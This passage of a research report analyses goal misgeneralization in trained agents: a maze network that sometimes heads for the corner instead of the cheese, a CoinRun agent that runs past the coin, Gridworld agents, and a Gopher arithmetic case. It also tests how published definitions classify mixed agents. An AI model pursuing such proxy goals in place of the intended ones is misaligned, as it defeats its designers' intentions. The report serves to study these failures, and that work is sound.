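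These smaller samples also show why the sizes of the coefficients deserve little trust. For network 5, the coefficient for steps is −0.348 in the small sample and −0.577 in the large one, while the coefficient for straight-line distance is −0.745 and −0.516. Straight-line distance therefore has the larger coefficient in magnitude in the small sample, and steps has the larger one in the large sample.

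There is good evidence that the mouse gets the cheese more often when the cheese is near the top-right corner or a short walk from the decision square. Straight-line distance to the cheese may have a separate effect, but this is unproven.

### Reaching the cheese and choosing it

The regressions predict whether the mouse reached the cheese, not whether it turned towards the cheese at the decision square. These can differ because the network gives a probability for each possible move and the game picks one at random according to those probabilities. A mouse can therefore set off towards the cheese and then wander away.

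This could make walking distance affect the results even if the mouse's choice at the decision square never changed. Suppose, for example, that a mouse always turns towards the cheese and then has a 2% chance at each step of giving up for good. It would reach cheese 5 steps away about 90% of the time, and cheese 40 steps away about 45% of the time. A regression on these results would make distance appear to reduce the mouse's chance of choosing the cheese, although it chose the cheese every time. Real mice can recover from a wrong step, so wandering probably has a smaller effect than in this example.

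Peli and Alex acknowledge the problem and partly answer it. They edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk from the decision square to the cheese without changing any straight-line distances. The longer walk reliably lowered the probability that the network assigned to the first step towards the cheese. Wandering cannot explain that result, because the probability was measured before the mouse could wander.

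They describe their experience with such edits as extensive but not rigorous, and do not report how many mazes they edited or how large the effect was. They made fewer edits to the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, because these are harder to make, and the results were mixed. They suspected that a regression on the network's preferences around the decision square would show the effect of this distance more clearly, but did not run one because of the extra work.

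The mouse can also change direction after the decision square. In one maze from the first write-up by Mini and colleagues, the mouse is three squares north of the cheese and still goes to the top-right corner. A record of where each run ended would count this as a failure to get the cheese, but a record of moves at the decision square might not. The network's probabilities at the decision square are the better measure of what the mouse pursues, preferably combined with its probabilities further along each branch.

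### What "depends on context" means here

Mini and colleagues call the network's goals context-dependent because, if features of the maze predict where the mouse goes, the maze must be influencing its choice and the mouse is not picking a target at random. The improvement in accuracy from 71.4% to 82.4% supports this. If the mouse got the cheese with the same 71.4% probability in every maze, no regression on distances could reliably beat the constant guess on unseen mazes.

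The result does not show how much of the mouse's choice is random. The regression mispredicts 17.6% of mazes, perhaps because it lacks a relevant feature, or because the mouse's own probabilities are close to even in those mazes. If the mouse has a 60% chance of getting the cheese in a given maze, it will fail there 40% of the time, and even knowing that probability exactly would not make it possible to predict which runs will fail. Running the mouse through each maze many times would distinguish these explanations, but the study used one run per maze.

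The regression alone also does not prove that distance is the cause. Cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze, and maze size is not among the eleven features, so part of the apparent effect of distance could be an effect of size. The edited mazes help here too, because the researchers report that they could raise or lower the mouse's success, with few side effects, by changing the distance from the cheese to the corner.

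The regression cannot show whether the network has several goals or a single unusual one. Peli and Alex had the impression that the effects of distance are fairly smooth. If so, there is no natural boundary between "cheese mazes" and "corner mazes", and a researcher who wants to sort mazes this way will have to pick a cut-off.

Because the mouse's choice depends on context, how often it reaches the cheese depends on the mazes used to test it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes a harder test of network 5, with 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares and the cheese always in the bottom-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in only 40% of them. In mazes of 25 by 25 squares with the cheese in the same corner, its success rate was extremely low. Some of the mazes may have had no decision square, so a mouse heading for the top-right corner could have picked up the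 cheese on the way. The 40% figure may therefore overstate how often the mouse pursued the cheese.

The same trained agent reaches the cheese in about seven mazes out of ten, in four out of ten, or in hardly any, depending on the set of test mazes. A researcher who labels agents by their most frequent behavior would call it a cheese-seeker on the first set and a corner-seeker on the other two.

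## Several goals, one unusual goal or a set of habits

If the label changes whenever the test mazes change, it would help to know what produces the behaviour. Network 5 may have several goals, with the maze determining which one it pursues. It may have a single goal that includes both the cheese and the corner. Or it may have no goal, only a large collection of habits, such as going up when the image looks a certain way.

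Before the researchers released their results, TurnTrout asked readers much the same question in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He invited them to divide 100% among a single objective that the network plans over, several goals that depend on context, and something weirder than both. TurnTrout is the forum name of Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze project and is the Alex in the statistics post. One reader put 0.5% on the single objective and 99% on something weirder. Another, who had already talked to the team about the results, mostly expected several goals.

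### Goals that depend on context

The team's own answer comes from shard theory, an account of how agents form goals and values. A shard is a part of the agent's decision-making that favours one kind of outcome and has more influence in some situations than in others. Peli and Alex describe the network's decisions as made by coalitions of shards, whose voting power varies with context. In the discussion under the first write-up by Mini and colleagues, the team adds that past rewards should predict which goals a situation will activate, and that each goal consists of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately.

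Network 5 was trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 block, so when a move clearly headed for the cheese and not just for the corner, the cheese was nearly always close to both the mouse and the corner. A cheese shard formed this way should influence the mouse most in mazes that resemble those situations. The mouse does get the cheese more often when the cheese is near the corner and a short walk from the decision square.

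The team also used shard theory to predict, before the project began, that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after accounting for walking distance. This is the least certain of the effects they found, which weakens the support it gives the theory.

One comment under the write-up argues that the mouse's training result contradicts a common view of training, in which reward determines the goal and inductive biases only decide between goals that earn equal reward. Going to the corner does not earn full reward when the cheese can be anywhere in the block, yet the mouse learned to do it. Another reader replied that hardly anyone holds this view, because it implies that training would always produce a network that memorized its training data. The result may also be consistent with the view. A mouse that runs towards the corner and turns to the cheese once it is close gets the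 cheese in nearly every training maze, so this mixed policy earns about as much reward as pure cheese-seeking.

Shard theory's main weakness here is its flexibility. If the mouse does something unexpected, a supporter can explain it by adding another shard or changing the conditions that activate an existing one, so only predictions made in advance support the theory.

### One goal that values both targets

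A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent with a utility function chooses whatever gives it the highest expected number. Suppose the mouse assigns a value C to the cheese and K to the corner, and multiplies each by γ for every step it has to walk. At a decision square a steps from the cheese and b steps from the corner, it prefers the cheese when γᵃC > γᵇK, which is the same as

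a − b < ln(C/K) / ln(1/γ).

For example, if the corner is worth twice as much as the cheese and γ is 0.9, the right-hand side is about −6.6, so the mouse goes to the cheese only if it is at least 7 steps nearer than the corner. The mouse would look like a mixed agent in tests even though its goal stayed the same.

The discount has to be fairly steep for this to work. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 in training. At that rate, a hundred extra steps lower a target's value by only about 10%, so the mouse would switch between targets only if it valued them almost equally.

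Recent experiments show that a fixed set of values can describe trained agents fairly well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some on one object and others on two objects in succession. They then tested each agent's choices between all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They modelled each agent's choices by assigning every object a score, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

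An agent with fixed scores can pursue the intended target in some situations and something else in others, depending on which objects are present. Agents trained on two objects, one after the other, kept some of their attraction to features of the first. But each rate in the experiment is an average over many mazes, which hides any effect of where the objects are, so the result is compatible with a mouse that is much more attracted to cheese when the cheese is near a corner.

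### The case against simple discounting

The formula contains only walking distances. Peli and Alex argue that if straight-line distances affect the mouse's choice in ways that walking distances cannot explain, the mouse does not have fixed values for the cheese and the corner that it discounts for time.

The argument rests on the well-supported finding that cheese near the corner is more attractive to the mouse, not on the disputed effect of the distance between the mouse and the cheese. Under the formula, cheese near the corner should if anything be less attractive, because the corner will then often be nearby as well. In one maze from the first write-up, the mouse makes a four-square detour to fetch cheese close to the corner. In another, it refuses a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. The formula implies that the second cheese should have been more attractive, because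 the walk to it was shorter and the walk to the corner was probably longer.

These results count against the simplest utility function but not against all of them. Peli and Alex concede that a different one might work, in which the mouse gets value every turn based on how close it is to the top-right corner, and extra value for being on the cheese. The mouse also discounts later value and does not know that taking the cheese ends the game.

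Suppose, using invented numbers, that standing d squares from the corner is worth 10/(1 + d) per turn, and that standing on the cheese adds 6. The corner is then worth 10 per turn. Cheese one square from the corner is worth 5 + 6 = 11, so the mouse would rather stay on the cheese. Cheese nine squares away is worth 1 + 6 = 7, so the mouse would rather go to the corner. Discounting makes a long walk to the cheese less attractive, which produces the other well-supported effect. Peli and Alex doubt that such a model would fit the data in detail, but they did not test it and say it deserves a fair chance.

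They also suspect that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through the maze. Their statistics cannot show this, because a mouse with one strange but fixed utility function and a mouse whose goals change with its location could make the same choice at the decision square. Telling them apart also requires the network's probabilities at other squares, which the team displayed as maps of arrows. Under the simple formula, a mouse that prefers the cheese at the decision square should prefer it even more along the branch, because each step towards the cheese brings it one step nearer and leaves the corner one step farther away. If the mouse regularly turned back halfway, its preferences would have changed.

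### Will more capable agents have simpler goals?

A commenter under Peli and Alex's post predicts that, as performance improves, describing the agent as a plain cheese-finder will become simpler and more accurate than describing it with shard theory. The commenter expects this to happen at or even below human-level capability. On this view, the mouse behaves oddly because its network is weak and its training task was narrow.

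Turner disagreed and offered to bet. He pointed out that even a network with a quarter of the channels in each layer learns to get the cheese every time in training. He also thinks that shards describe humans and GPT-4 better than a single fixed objective does. The commenter would bet at even odds that an agent trained with DreamerV3, a more sophisticated algorithm, would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by this, and the discussion ends without a test.

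Part of the prediction is true by definition, since an agent that gets the cheese in almost every maze is well described as a cheese-finder. It is harder to tell whether greater skill brings an agent closer to the intended target. It may not necessarily do so, since the agent in CoinRun skilfully avoids monsters and obstacles but still goes past the coin.

### Habits without a goal

One argument for habits is that the network has no memory, so it cannot choose a target at the decision square and then stick to it. At every step, it calculates the probability of each move from the current image alone. Turner thinks it is nearly impossible for this kind of network to learn an explicit search for the best path, because its architecture is so poorly suited to representing search. The network may therefore contain only a large set of small rules that link visual patterns to moves and together look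 like the pursuit of a goal.

These rules would have to be quite sophisticated, because the mouse finds its way through mazes it has never seen, where going up and right whenever possible would lead it into dead ends. Habits that can do this have much in common with a goal. Still, the habit explanation makes its own prediction that the mouse's choice should depend on the particular walls and patterns in the image, even when every distance stays the same.

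### Changing one distance at a time

The table compares what the explanations predict for two kinds of edit to a maze. Both edits leave the walk to the corner unchanged.

| Explanation | Longer walk to the cheese, same straight-line distance | Greater straight-line distance to the cheese, same walk |
|---|---|---|
| Several goals that depend on context | Mouse chooses the cheese less often | Mouse chooses the cheese less often |
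| One utility function with simple discounting | Mouse chooses the cheese less often | No change |
| Habits | Depends on which walls the edit moves | Depends on how the image changes |

Lengthening the walk does make the mouse less likely to head for the cheese, but this is weak evidence for any one explanation over the others. The straight-line edits would be more informative, but their results are mixed. Even a clear effect of straight-line distance would rule out only simple discounting, since a more unusual utility function could include that distance and habits could respond to it. A researcher could test for habits by lengthening the walk by the same number of steps in several ways. If the mouse's choice varied a lot between these versions, distance would be a poor description of what it responds to.

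These comparisons also assume that the mouse has only two possible targets. Mini and colleagues at first expected to find only a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and dismissed mazes where the mouse did something else as exceptions. They now think that the mouse has some kind of top-right goal but that its goals are richer than "cheese" plus "top-right". In one of their examples, the unedited mouse settles towards the bottom right.

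### Channels that track the cheese

Researchers can test some of these ideas more directly by looking inside the network. About halfway through its calculation, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues examined these grids while moving the cheese around and found eleven channels that track its location. Channel 55, for instance, has positive numbers where the cheese is and mostly negative numbers elsewhere.

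A channel can contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use, so the researchers also tested whether these eleven affect the mouse's moves. They ran the network on one maze, replaced the numbers in the eleven channels with the numbers the same channels had in another maze, and let the network finish its calculation. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, numbers from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's moves.

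Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore uses the channels largely as a record of where the cheese is, although the 11% suggests that they carry some other information too. The 40% does not measure how often the mouse pursues the cheese, because the move may stay the same if both cheese locations lie along the same branch or if the mouse was already heading for the corner.

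Another measurement gave a weaker result. Over all open squares in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the move probabilities by an average of 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with the cheese in a random place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. The team had expected a larger contrast. Averaging over every square probably understates the effect, since at many squares the sensible move is the same wherever the cheese is.

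The researchers could also steer the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage. Setting a number in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner, and the mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

They scored this steering by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps along the path. If every step has a probability of 0.7, a ten-step path scores 0.7, although the mouse would complete it without a wrong step only about 3% of the time. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Placing real cheese at the target worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

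Changing one number that represents a place can redirect the mouse's whole route, so at least part of the network works out moves from a target location. This makes it less likely that the mouse has only local habits. But it doesn't favour several goals over one, because an agent with a single utility function would also need to represent the cheese's location.

### The cheese vector

The team also tried to stop the mouse from heading for the cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and subtracted the internal numbers without cheese from those with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's calculation at every later step greatly reduced the probability of heading for the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect.

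This asymmetry would make sense if the vector affects what the mouse sees, as Peli suggested during the project. Subtracting the vector would hide the cheese, while adding it would only repeat information the network already has. In many mazes, the mouse with the vector subtracted behaves just as it does when there is no cheese. The vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In a few mazes, however, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese have different effects, so hiding the cheese doesn't fully explain what subtracting the vector does.

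A commenter raised a similar question about channel 55, asking why the team called it part of the mouse's motivation when it might only represent a belief about where the cheese is. One team member replied that different channels seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. Another said that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation. Both replies are reasonable, but neither refutes the commenter's point, because changing where an agent believes its target is will redirect it under almost any account of its goals.

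The team made a similar vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a copy in which the path reached farther into the top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. The influences of the cheese and the corner are therefore at least partly separable, as shard theory predicts. But a single utility function with one term for each target could be separable in the same way.

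### Channels that give directions

The later project that tested network 5 with cheese in the bottom-right corner examined the last convolutional layer, which is closer to the network's output. Several channels there seem to stand for directions, with high values in channel 121 meaning "go up" and high values in channel 73 meaning "go right".

These directions reliably lead to the cheese in mazes where it is in the training block, but in other mazes they often lead to the corner. The researcher examined large mazes in which the mouse was at the decision square and channel 73 was high. The mouse went right in 98% of them, whether or not the cheese was in the training block. Going right always led to the cheese when it was in the block, but when it was outside, going right led to the cheese in 33% of the mazes and to the corner in 65%.

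Switching off channel 121 raised the mouse's success from 40% to 52% in the 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. This shows that the channel affects the mouse's moves. It is weaker evidence about goals, because going up is rarely useful in those mazes, so reducing the tendency to go up could help almost any mouse.

The researcher hypothesizes that many components each contribute toward a particular move, and that the final layers add up these contributions. Direction channels near the output are to be expected even in a network with a goal, which must turn that goal into moves at some point, so they don't show that the network is a set of habits, though the hypothesis sounds like one. The project doesn't explain why the channels point to the corner, which is the important question. The researcher offers what he calls a wild guess, that the mouse first learned to go to the corner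 and then to the cheese, and that training stopped before the older goal had disappeared.

### When two parts of an agent disagree

CoinRun is further complicated because training produces both an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to evaluate the actor's moves.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level, since its estimates were much higher there than elsewhere and the coin made no noticeable difference.

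The agent then played levels with an end wall it could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic should have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic placed a high value on reaching the wall and the actor moved right, although the designers had rewarded the agent for getting the coin.

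Anyone classifying this agent has to choose between recording the actor's goal and the critic's. After training, the critic plays no part in choosing moves, so a label for the agent's behaviour should describe the actor. The critic matters more if the agent will keep learning, because its errors can shape what the actor does next. Here the agent counts as a proxy case either way, because both parts miss the intended target. The label would depend on the choice if the critic valued the coin but the actor ran past it.

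The maze network also has a value output. TurnTrout asked readers to predict how often the move this output ranks highest is also the policy's most probable move, but the first write-up lists this comparison among work still to be released.

### What internal evidence can support

Finding a target inside a network is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reach a goal square in a text grid. They could reconstruct a coarse map from the model's internal activity, including the goal's approximate location, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

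Other objects still distracted the model. In grids with a useless key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent can therefore represent and usually pursue the intended target while something else also influences its route.

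Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to establish an agent's goals, partly because a lack of skill can look like a lack of interest. Internal evidence helps. If a researcher can read the cheese's location from a network, the code "represents the intended target" is justified. If changing that information changes the mouse's moves, the code "uses the intended target" is justified too. Both codes apply to Network 5, so it can't be described as a mouse that only knows how to go to the corner.

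A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The CoinRun critic does not respond to the coin, but the actor still might in some way. Even in the well-studied maze network, the researchers concluded that they had missed some of the circuits that track cheese.

Neither code determines whether an agent should be counted among the intended cases. A mouse that used the cheese's location to choose its path in 2% of diverging mazes would receive the same two codes as one that did so in 98%.

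## How published definitions label a mixed agent

A definition of goal misgeneralization should determine how to classify a mixed agent. Three of the papers discussed so far give a formal definition, and one hypothetical example is enough to test them. A mouse that always got the cheese in training runs ten unfamiliar mazes, each with a single fork where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. It goes to the cheese in seven mazes and to the corner in three, and never gets stuck.

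None of the three definitions labels this mouse until somebody supplies a missing threshold, and the label depends on which threshold they supply.

### Goals against input–output rules

Langosco and colleagues say that an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in testing and a goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed input–output rule does. For the second condition they borrow a method from *Agents and Devices* (2018) by Orseau, McGill and Legg. An "agent" in this method is a policy that pursues some reward function R, while a "device" d is a table that lists an action for each observation. The method compares two probabilities for the path τ that the policy took:

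p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices

Here η is the prior, the weight the researcher gives each goal or device before seeing any behaviour. The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its test paths.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible goal was to reach one particular cell, and all goals had equal weight. A device's only input was whether the cell in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. With four possible moves for each of these four cell types, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible devices. Both agents and devices move at random a fraction ε of the time. The researchers averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1 because nobody knows ε in advance.

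The method worked on the clear cases. For paths that led straight to the place where the goal used to be, p_agt was about 8 million times larger than p_dev. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the probability of an agent was about 7%. The paths came from scripted policies rather than a trained network, and none of those policies was mixed.

The published figures suggest that the method would favour the agent explanation for the mouse. In every maze the mouse walks directly to the cheese or to the corner, and the script produced paths of both kinds. Paths to the actual target had an average −log p of 10.5 under the agent explanation and 30.5 under the device explanation (smaller means more probable). For paths to the old location, the averages were 14.1 and 30. A mix of seven paths to the target and three to the old location would average about 11.6 and 30.4, which favours the agent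 explanation by a factor of more than 100 million.

The mouse is therefore goal-directed, and its label depends entirely on whether cheese in seven mazes out of ten is "low" reward.

### One goal for all ten mazes

This comparison treats each maze separately, so it allows the mouse a different goal in each one. The following calculation adapts the method to the harder question of whether a single goal explains all ten choices. It uses only the choices at the forks and leaves out the skill the mouse needs to move through the mazes.

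Each fork has two branches. A mouse that acts at random a fraction ε of the time takes the branch towards its goal with probability 1 − ε/2, because half of its random choices are right, and the other branch with probability ε/2. A coin flip can model a device that cannot detect where the cheese is, because nothing would make it favour either branch. The last row of the table is a context rule, such as "go to the cheese if it is near the corner, and otherwise to the corner", that happens to predict all ten choices.

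| Explanation | Probability of the ten choices | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always pursues the cheese | ∫₀¹ (1 − ε/2)⁷ (ε/2)³ dε | 0.00134 |
| Always pursues the corner | ∫₀¹ (1 − ε/2)³ (ε/2)⁷ dε | 0.00017 |
| Flips a coin | (1/2)¹⁰ | 0.00098 |
| Follows the context rule | ∫₀¹ (1 − ε/2)¹⁰ dε | 0.182 |

The choices are about eight times as likely under "cheese" as under "corner", but only 1.4 times as likely as under a coin. Even that small advantage can disappear, because p_agt is an average over the possible goals. If cheese and corner have equal prior weight, the average is 0.00076, which is less than the coin's 0.00098. p_agt exceeds the coin's figure only when cheese has more than about 69% of the weight. A researcher who starts with no opinion about which target the mouse prefers would therefore conclude that its choices do not show a goal.

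### The price of a context rule

The ten choices are 135 times more probable under the context rule than under "cheese", and 186 times more probable than under a coin flip.

But anyone who has seen the ten choices can write a rule that predicts them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to list "cheese" or "corner" for ten mazes, and one of these lists must match all ten choices. If all 1,024 share the prior equally, their average probability for the observed choices is exactly 1/1,024, the same as for the coin, because the matching list's high likelihood is offset by its small share of the prior. A context rule beats the coin only if it has a prior weight of more than 1/186, and it beats "cheese" only if it has more than 1/135 of the weight that "cheese" has.

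A simple rule proposed in advance can meet this requirement. Suppose a researcher predicts, before testing, that the mouse will go to the cheese when the cheese is within some unknown distance of the corner. Ranking the ten mazes by the cheese's distance from the corner leaves eleven places for the cut-off. If one of them predicts every choice and all eleven have equal weight, the average probability is about 0.021, or 21 times the coin's.

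The advantage mostly disappears if the researcher picks the feature after looking at the results. Mini and colleagues examined eleven features of each maze. Allowing either direction for each feature gives 22 families of rules, so the successful family gets 1/22 of the weight and contributes only 0.00095 to the average.

More mazes would help, because the evidence accumulates while the prior penalty stays the same. If the mouse went to the cheese in 14 of 20 mazes and the rule predicted all 20 choices, those choices would be about 40,000 times more probable under the rule than under "cheese".

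It is less clear whether a successful context rule would make the mouse an agent or a device. The rule fits neither category in the grid experiment, because every goal there is a single square and a device takes only one cell as input. The general definition allows any reward function and any policy. A researcher could write the rule as a reward function in which the cheese's value depends on its location, which raises p_agt, or as a table that takes the whole maze as input, which raises p_dev. The researcher would still have to choose between describing the mouse as having one unusual goal and describing it as having a set of habits.

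### Goals that switch over time

Langosco and colleagues say they left out the "switching prior" that Orseau, McGill and Legg used. In general, a switching prior gives some weight to explanations that change partway through a sequence, such as a policy that pursues one goal for a while and then another. It helps with only some mixed agents.

Suppose the prior says that the mouse starts with either goal with equal probability and keeps its goal from one maze to the next with probability 0.9. If it went to the cheese in the first seven mazes and to the corner in the last three, a single switch of goal explains all ten choices, and their probability is at least 0.0039, four times what a fair coin would give. If the three corner choices came in the third, sixth and ninth mazes, the mouse would have to switch goals six times, which has a prior probability of about 4 in 10 million. A mouse that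 picks its goal afresh in every maze, with equal probability, would produce the ten choices with probability 1/1,024, the same as a fair coin.

A switching prior therefore suits a mouse that changes its goal over time, including one that sets off for the cheese and turns back. When the goal depends on the layout, a switching prior makes the result depend on the order in which the researcher ran the mazes, even though that order shouldn't matter.

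### Capable, inconsistent and consistent

Shah and colleagues avoid priors altogether. Under their definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal in a test setting if three things are true:

- it has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal there,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The paper provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if a researcher could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training a new model from scratch. The model's behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing a task if it does the task well without any tuning.

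The capability condition in Shah and colleagues' definition is stricter than anything in the definition by Langosco and colleagues. Suppose a mouse's network cannot detect cheese, but the mouse walks skilfully to the corner in every maze. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization, whereas Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure if teaching the mouse to find cheese took as long as training from scratch. The mixed mouse very likely meets the condition, because it already finds the cheese in most mazes.

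The other two conditions depend on what it means to do a task "well". Let t be the smallest share of forks that qualifies. The mouse chooses the cheese at 70% of forks and the corner at 30%, so there are three possibilities if only those two goals are considered:

| Smallest share that counts as "well" | Consistent with cheese? | Consistent with corner? | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|---|
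| 30% or less | Yes | Yes | No |
| Above 30%, up to 70% | Yes | No | No |
| Above 70% | No | No | No |

This mouse is not a case of goal misgeneralization at any value of t. If t is low, the mouse is consistent with the intended goal, and if t is high, it has no goal to which it could have misgeneralized. If the mouse instead chose the cheese three times and the corner seven times, it would be a case of goal misgeneralization for any t above 30% and up to 70%.

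The result changes if "some other goal" can be a combined one. The mouse performs perfectly at "cheese in these mazes, corner in those", so it is a clear case of goal misgeneralization when t is above 70%. Shah and colleagues say their examples should meet a related requirement, that there is "some non-trivial task on which the model achieves a near-optimal score". The task must be non-trivial because every model is optimal at the task of doing whatever it does. Shah and colleagues do not explain how complicated a combined goal can be before it becomes trivial in this way.

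### Goals in the middle of a spectrum

Shah and colleagues don't always draw a sharp division in their own examples. In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets a reward of +1 for each apple and -1 for each monster it hits without a shield. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

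The researchers trained one group of agents on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present, and tested them on episodes of 200 steps. Late in a long episode, the monsters are often all dead, so shields are useless. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting too many shields and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

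The paper describes the possible goals as a spectrum from the intended goal, "prefer shields only when monsters are present", to the maximally misgeneralized goal, "prefer shields always". It places the agents trained on short episodes "in the middle of the spectrum".

This is hard to reconcile with a near-optimal score on some task, since an agent between two extremes is not the best at either. The paper's summary of its examples avoids this problem by listing the misgeneralized goal as "collect apples and shields", which covers both. But the researchers compare the agents only with differently trained agents and a random one, not with an agent that does its best to collect apples and shields, so it is unclear how close to optimal the behaviour is.

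The published curves also average over eight training runs, after the researchers discarded the best and worst of ten. Eight agents that each moderately overvalue shields could produce the same average as four that always prefer shields and four that behave as intended. Only the agents in the first group are mixed in this report's sense, and distinguishing the two cases requires results for each run.

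### An agent whose goal changes as it learns

Tree Gridworld has no separate test at all. An agent on a grid of 10 by 10 squares earns +1 for every tree it chops, and it keeps learning without ever starting over. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing. With n trees left, the chance of a new one at each step is

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

The intended goal is to chop trees sustainably, and the proxy is to chop them as fast as possible. The chance that a new tree grows at each step is about 22% with five trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none, so an agent that chops the last tree can expect to wait a very long time for another.

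Early in training, the agent chops so poorly that chopping faster always increases its reward, so the same behavior serves both the intended goal and the proxy. It then becomes good enough to chop down every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward collapses. Much later, it learns to leave the last one to three trees standing. By the end of training, it has almost no tendency to chop when there are six or fewer trees and a strong one when there are seven or more.

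Shah and colleagues measured this interest separately for every number of trees from one to ten, at many points in training. The network's label would change over training, and during the transition it would also depend on the number of trees. Their chart of these measurements therefore gives much more information than any single label could.

Tree Gridworld also shows that an agent can behave differently in different situations without being mixed. The fully trained agent chops trees in some situations and refrains in others, as its designers intended. In Monster Gridworld, the intended policy likewise switches from shields to apples. To tell whether an agent is mixed, a researcher has to compare the point where it switches with the point where the intended policy does.

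### An error in one situation out of four

The remaining example involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluates the expression. Every worked example had two unknowns, and the researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero, one, two or three.

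The model asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a pointless question. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked for the value of 6 before answering. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

The proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour only on expressions without unknowns, where the model typically follows the proxy. On the three kinds of expression with one or more unknowns, both lead to the same behaviour, so those tests cannot distinguish them. Someone who counts all four kinds equally could say that the model behaves as intended three times out of four and call it mixed, but it is close to a pure proxy case.

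The mouse is different because all ten of its forks are diverging situations. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a researcher could still treat it like Gopher by splitting the mazes into two test settings. The mouse would be consistent with the cheese goal in one setting and would misgeneralize in the other. Shah and colleagues accept this kind of result, noting that an agent's goal, in their sense, depends on the environment and need not be unique. The label would then apply to the mouse in a particular set of mazes and could not be used in an entry for the mouse as a whole.

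### Near-equality with a proxy-maximizer

Armstrong and colleagues compare policies directly. Let π be the agent's policy, and let π_R be a policy that maximizes the intended reward R. The agent misgeneralizes its goal if there is another reward function R′ such that

in training, π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R

in testing, π ≈ π_R′, but π_R′ ≉ π_R.

The agent behaves like an R′-maximizer throughout, but like an R-maximizer only in training. The paper does not specify how closely behavior must match to count as "≈".

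The mouse fails the test when R′ is "go to the corner", because it acts differently from a corner-maximizer at seven forks out of ten, which is above any sensible tolerance.

When mice are trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 by 5 block, seeking the corner and seeking the cheese already lead to different behavior in training. Under the definition's training condition, the mouse therefore cannot count as having misgeneralized to the corner goal unless the tolerance is wide enough to ignore that difference. The definition fits CoinRun much better, because the two goals never diverge there in training.

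However, the definition only requires that some R′ exists, and R′ can be any reward function. A combined reward that favours the cheese in the seven mazes and the corner in the other three matches the mouse's behaviour in all ten. This reward differs from the intended one at three of the ten forks, so the mouse misgeneralizes if a 30% difference is too large to count as "≈".

This freedom makes the formula too broad. Every agent with a fixed policy maximizes a reward function that gives 1 whenever the agent makes the move it would have made anyway. An agent that did well in training and then spends every test stuck against a wall would therefore satisfy the formula, although this is a textbook failure of capability. Armstrong and colleagues exclude such agents in their informal description, which requires the agent to continue acting capably, but the formula omits this condition. Langosco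 and colleagues limit tailor-made goals with a prior that gives each one little weight, and Shah and colleagues rely on the word "non-trivial" to limit them.

### Words without thresholds

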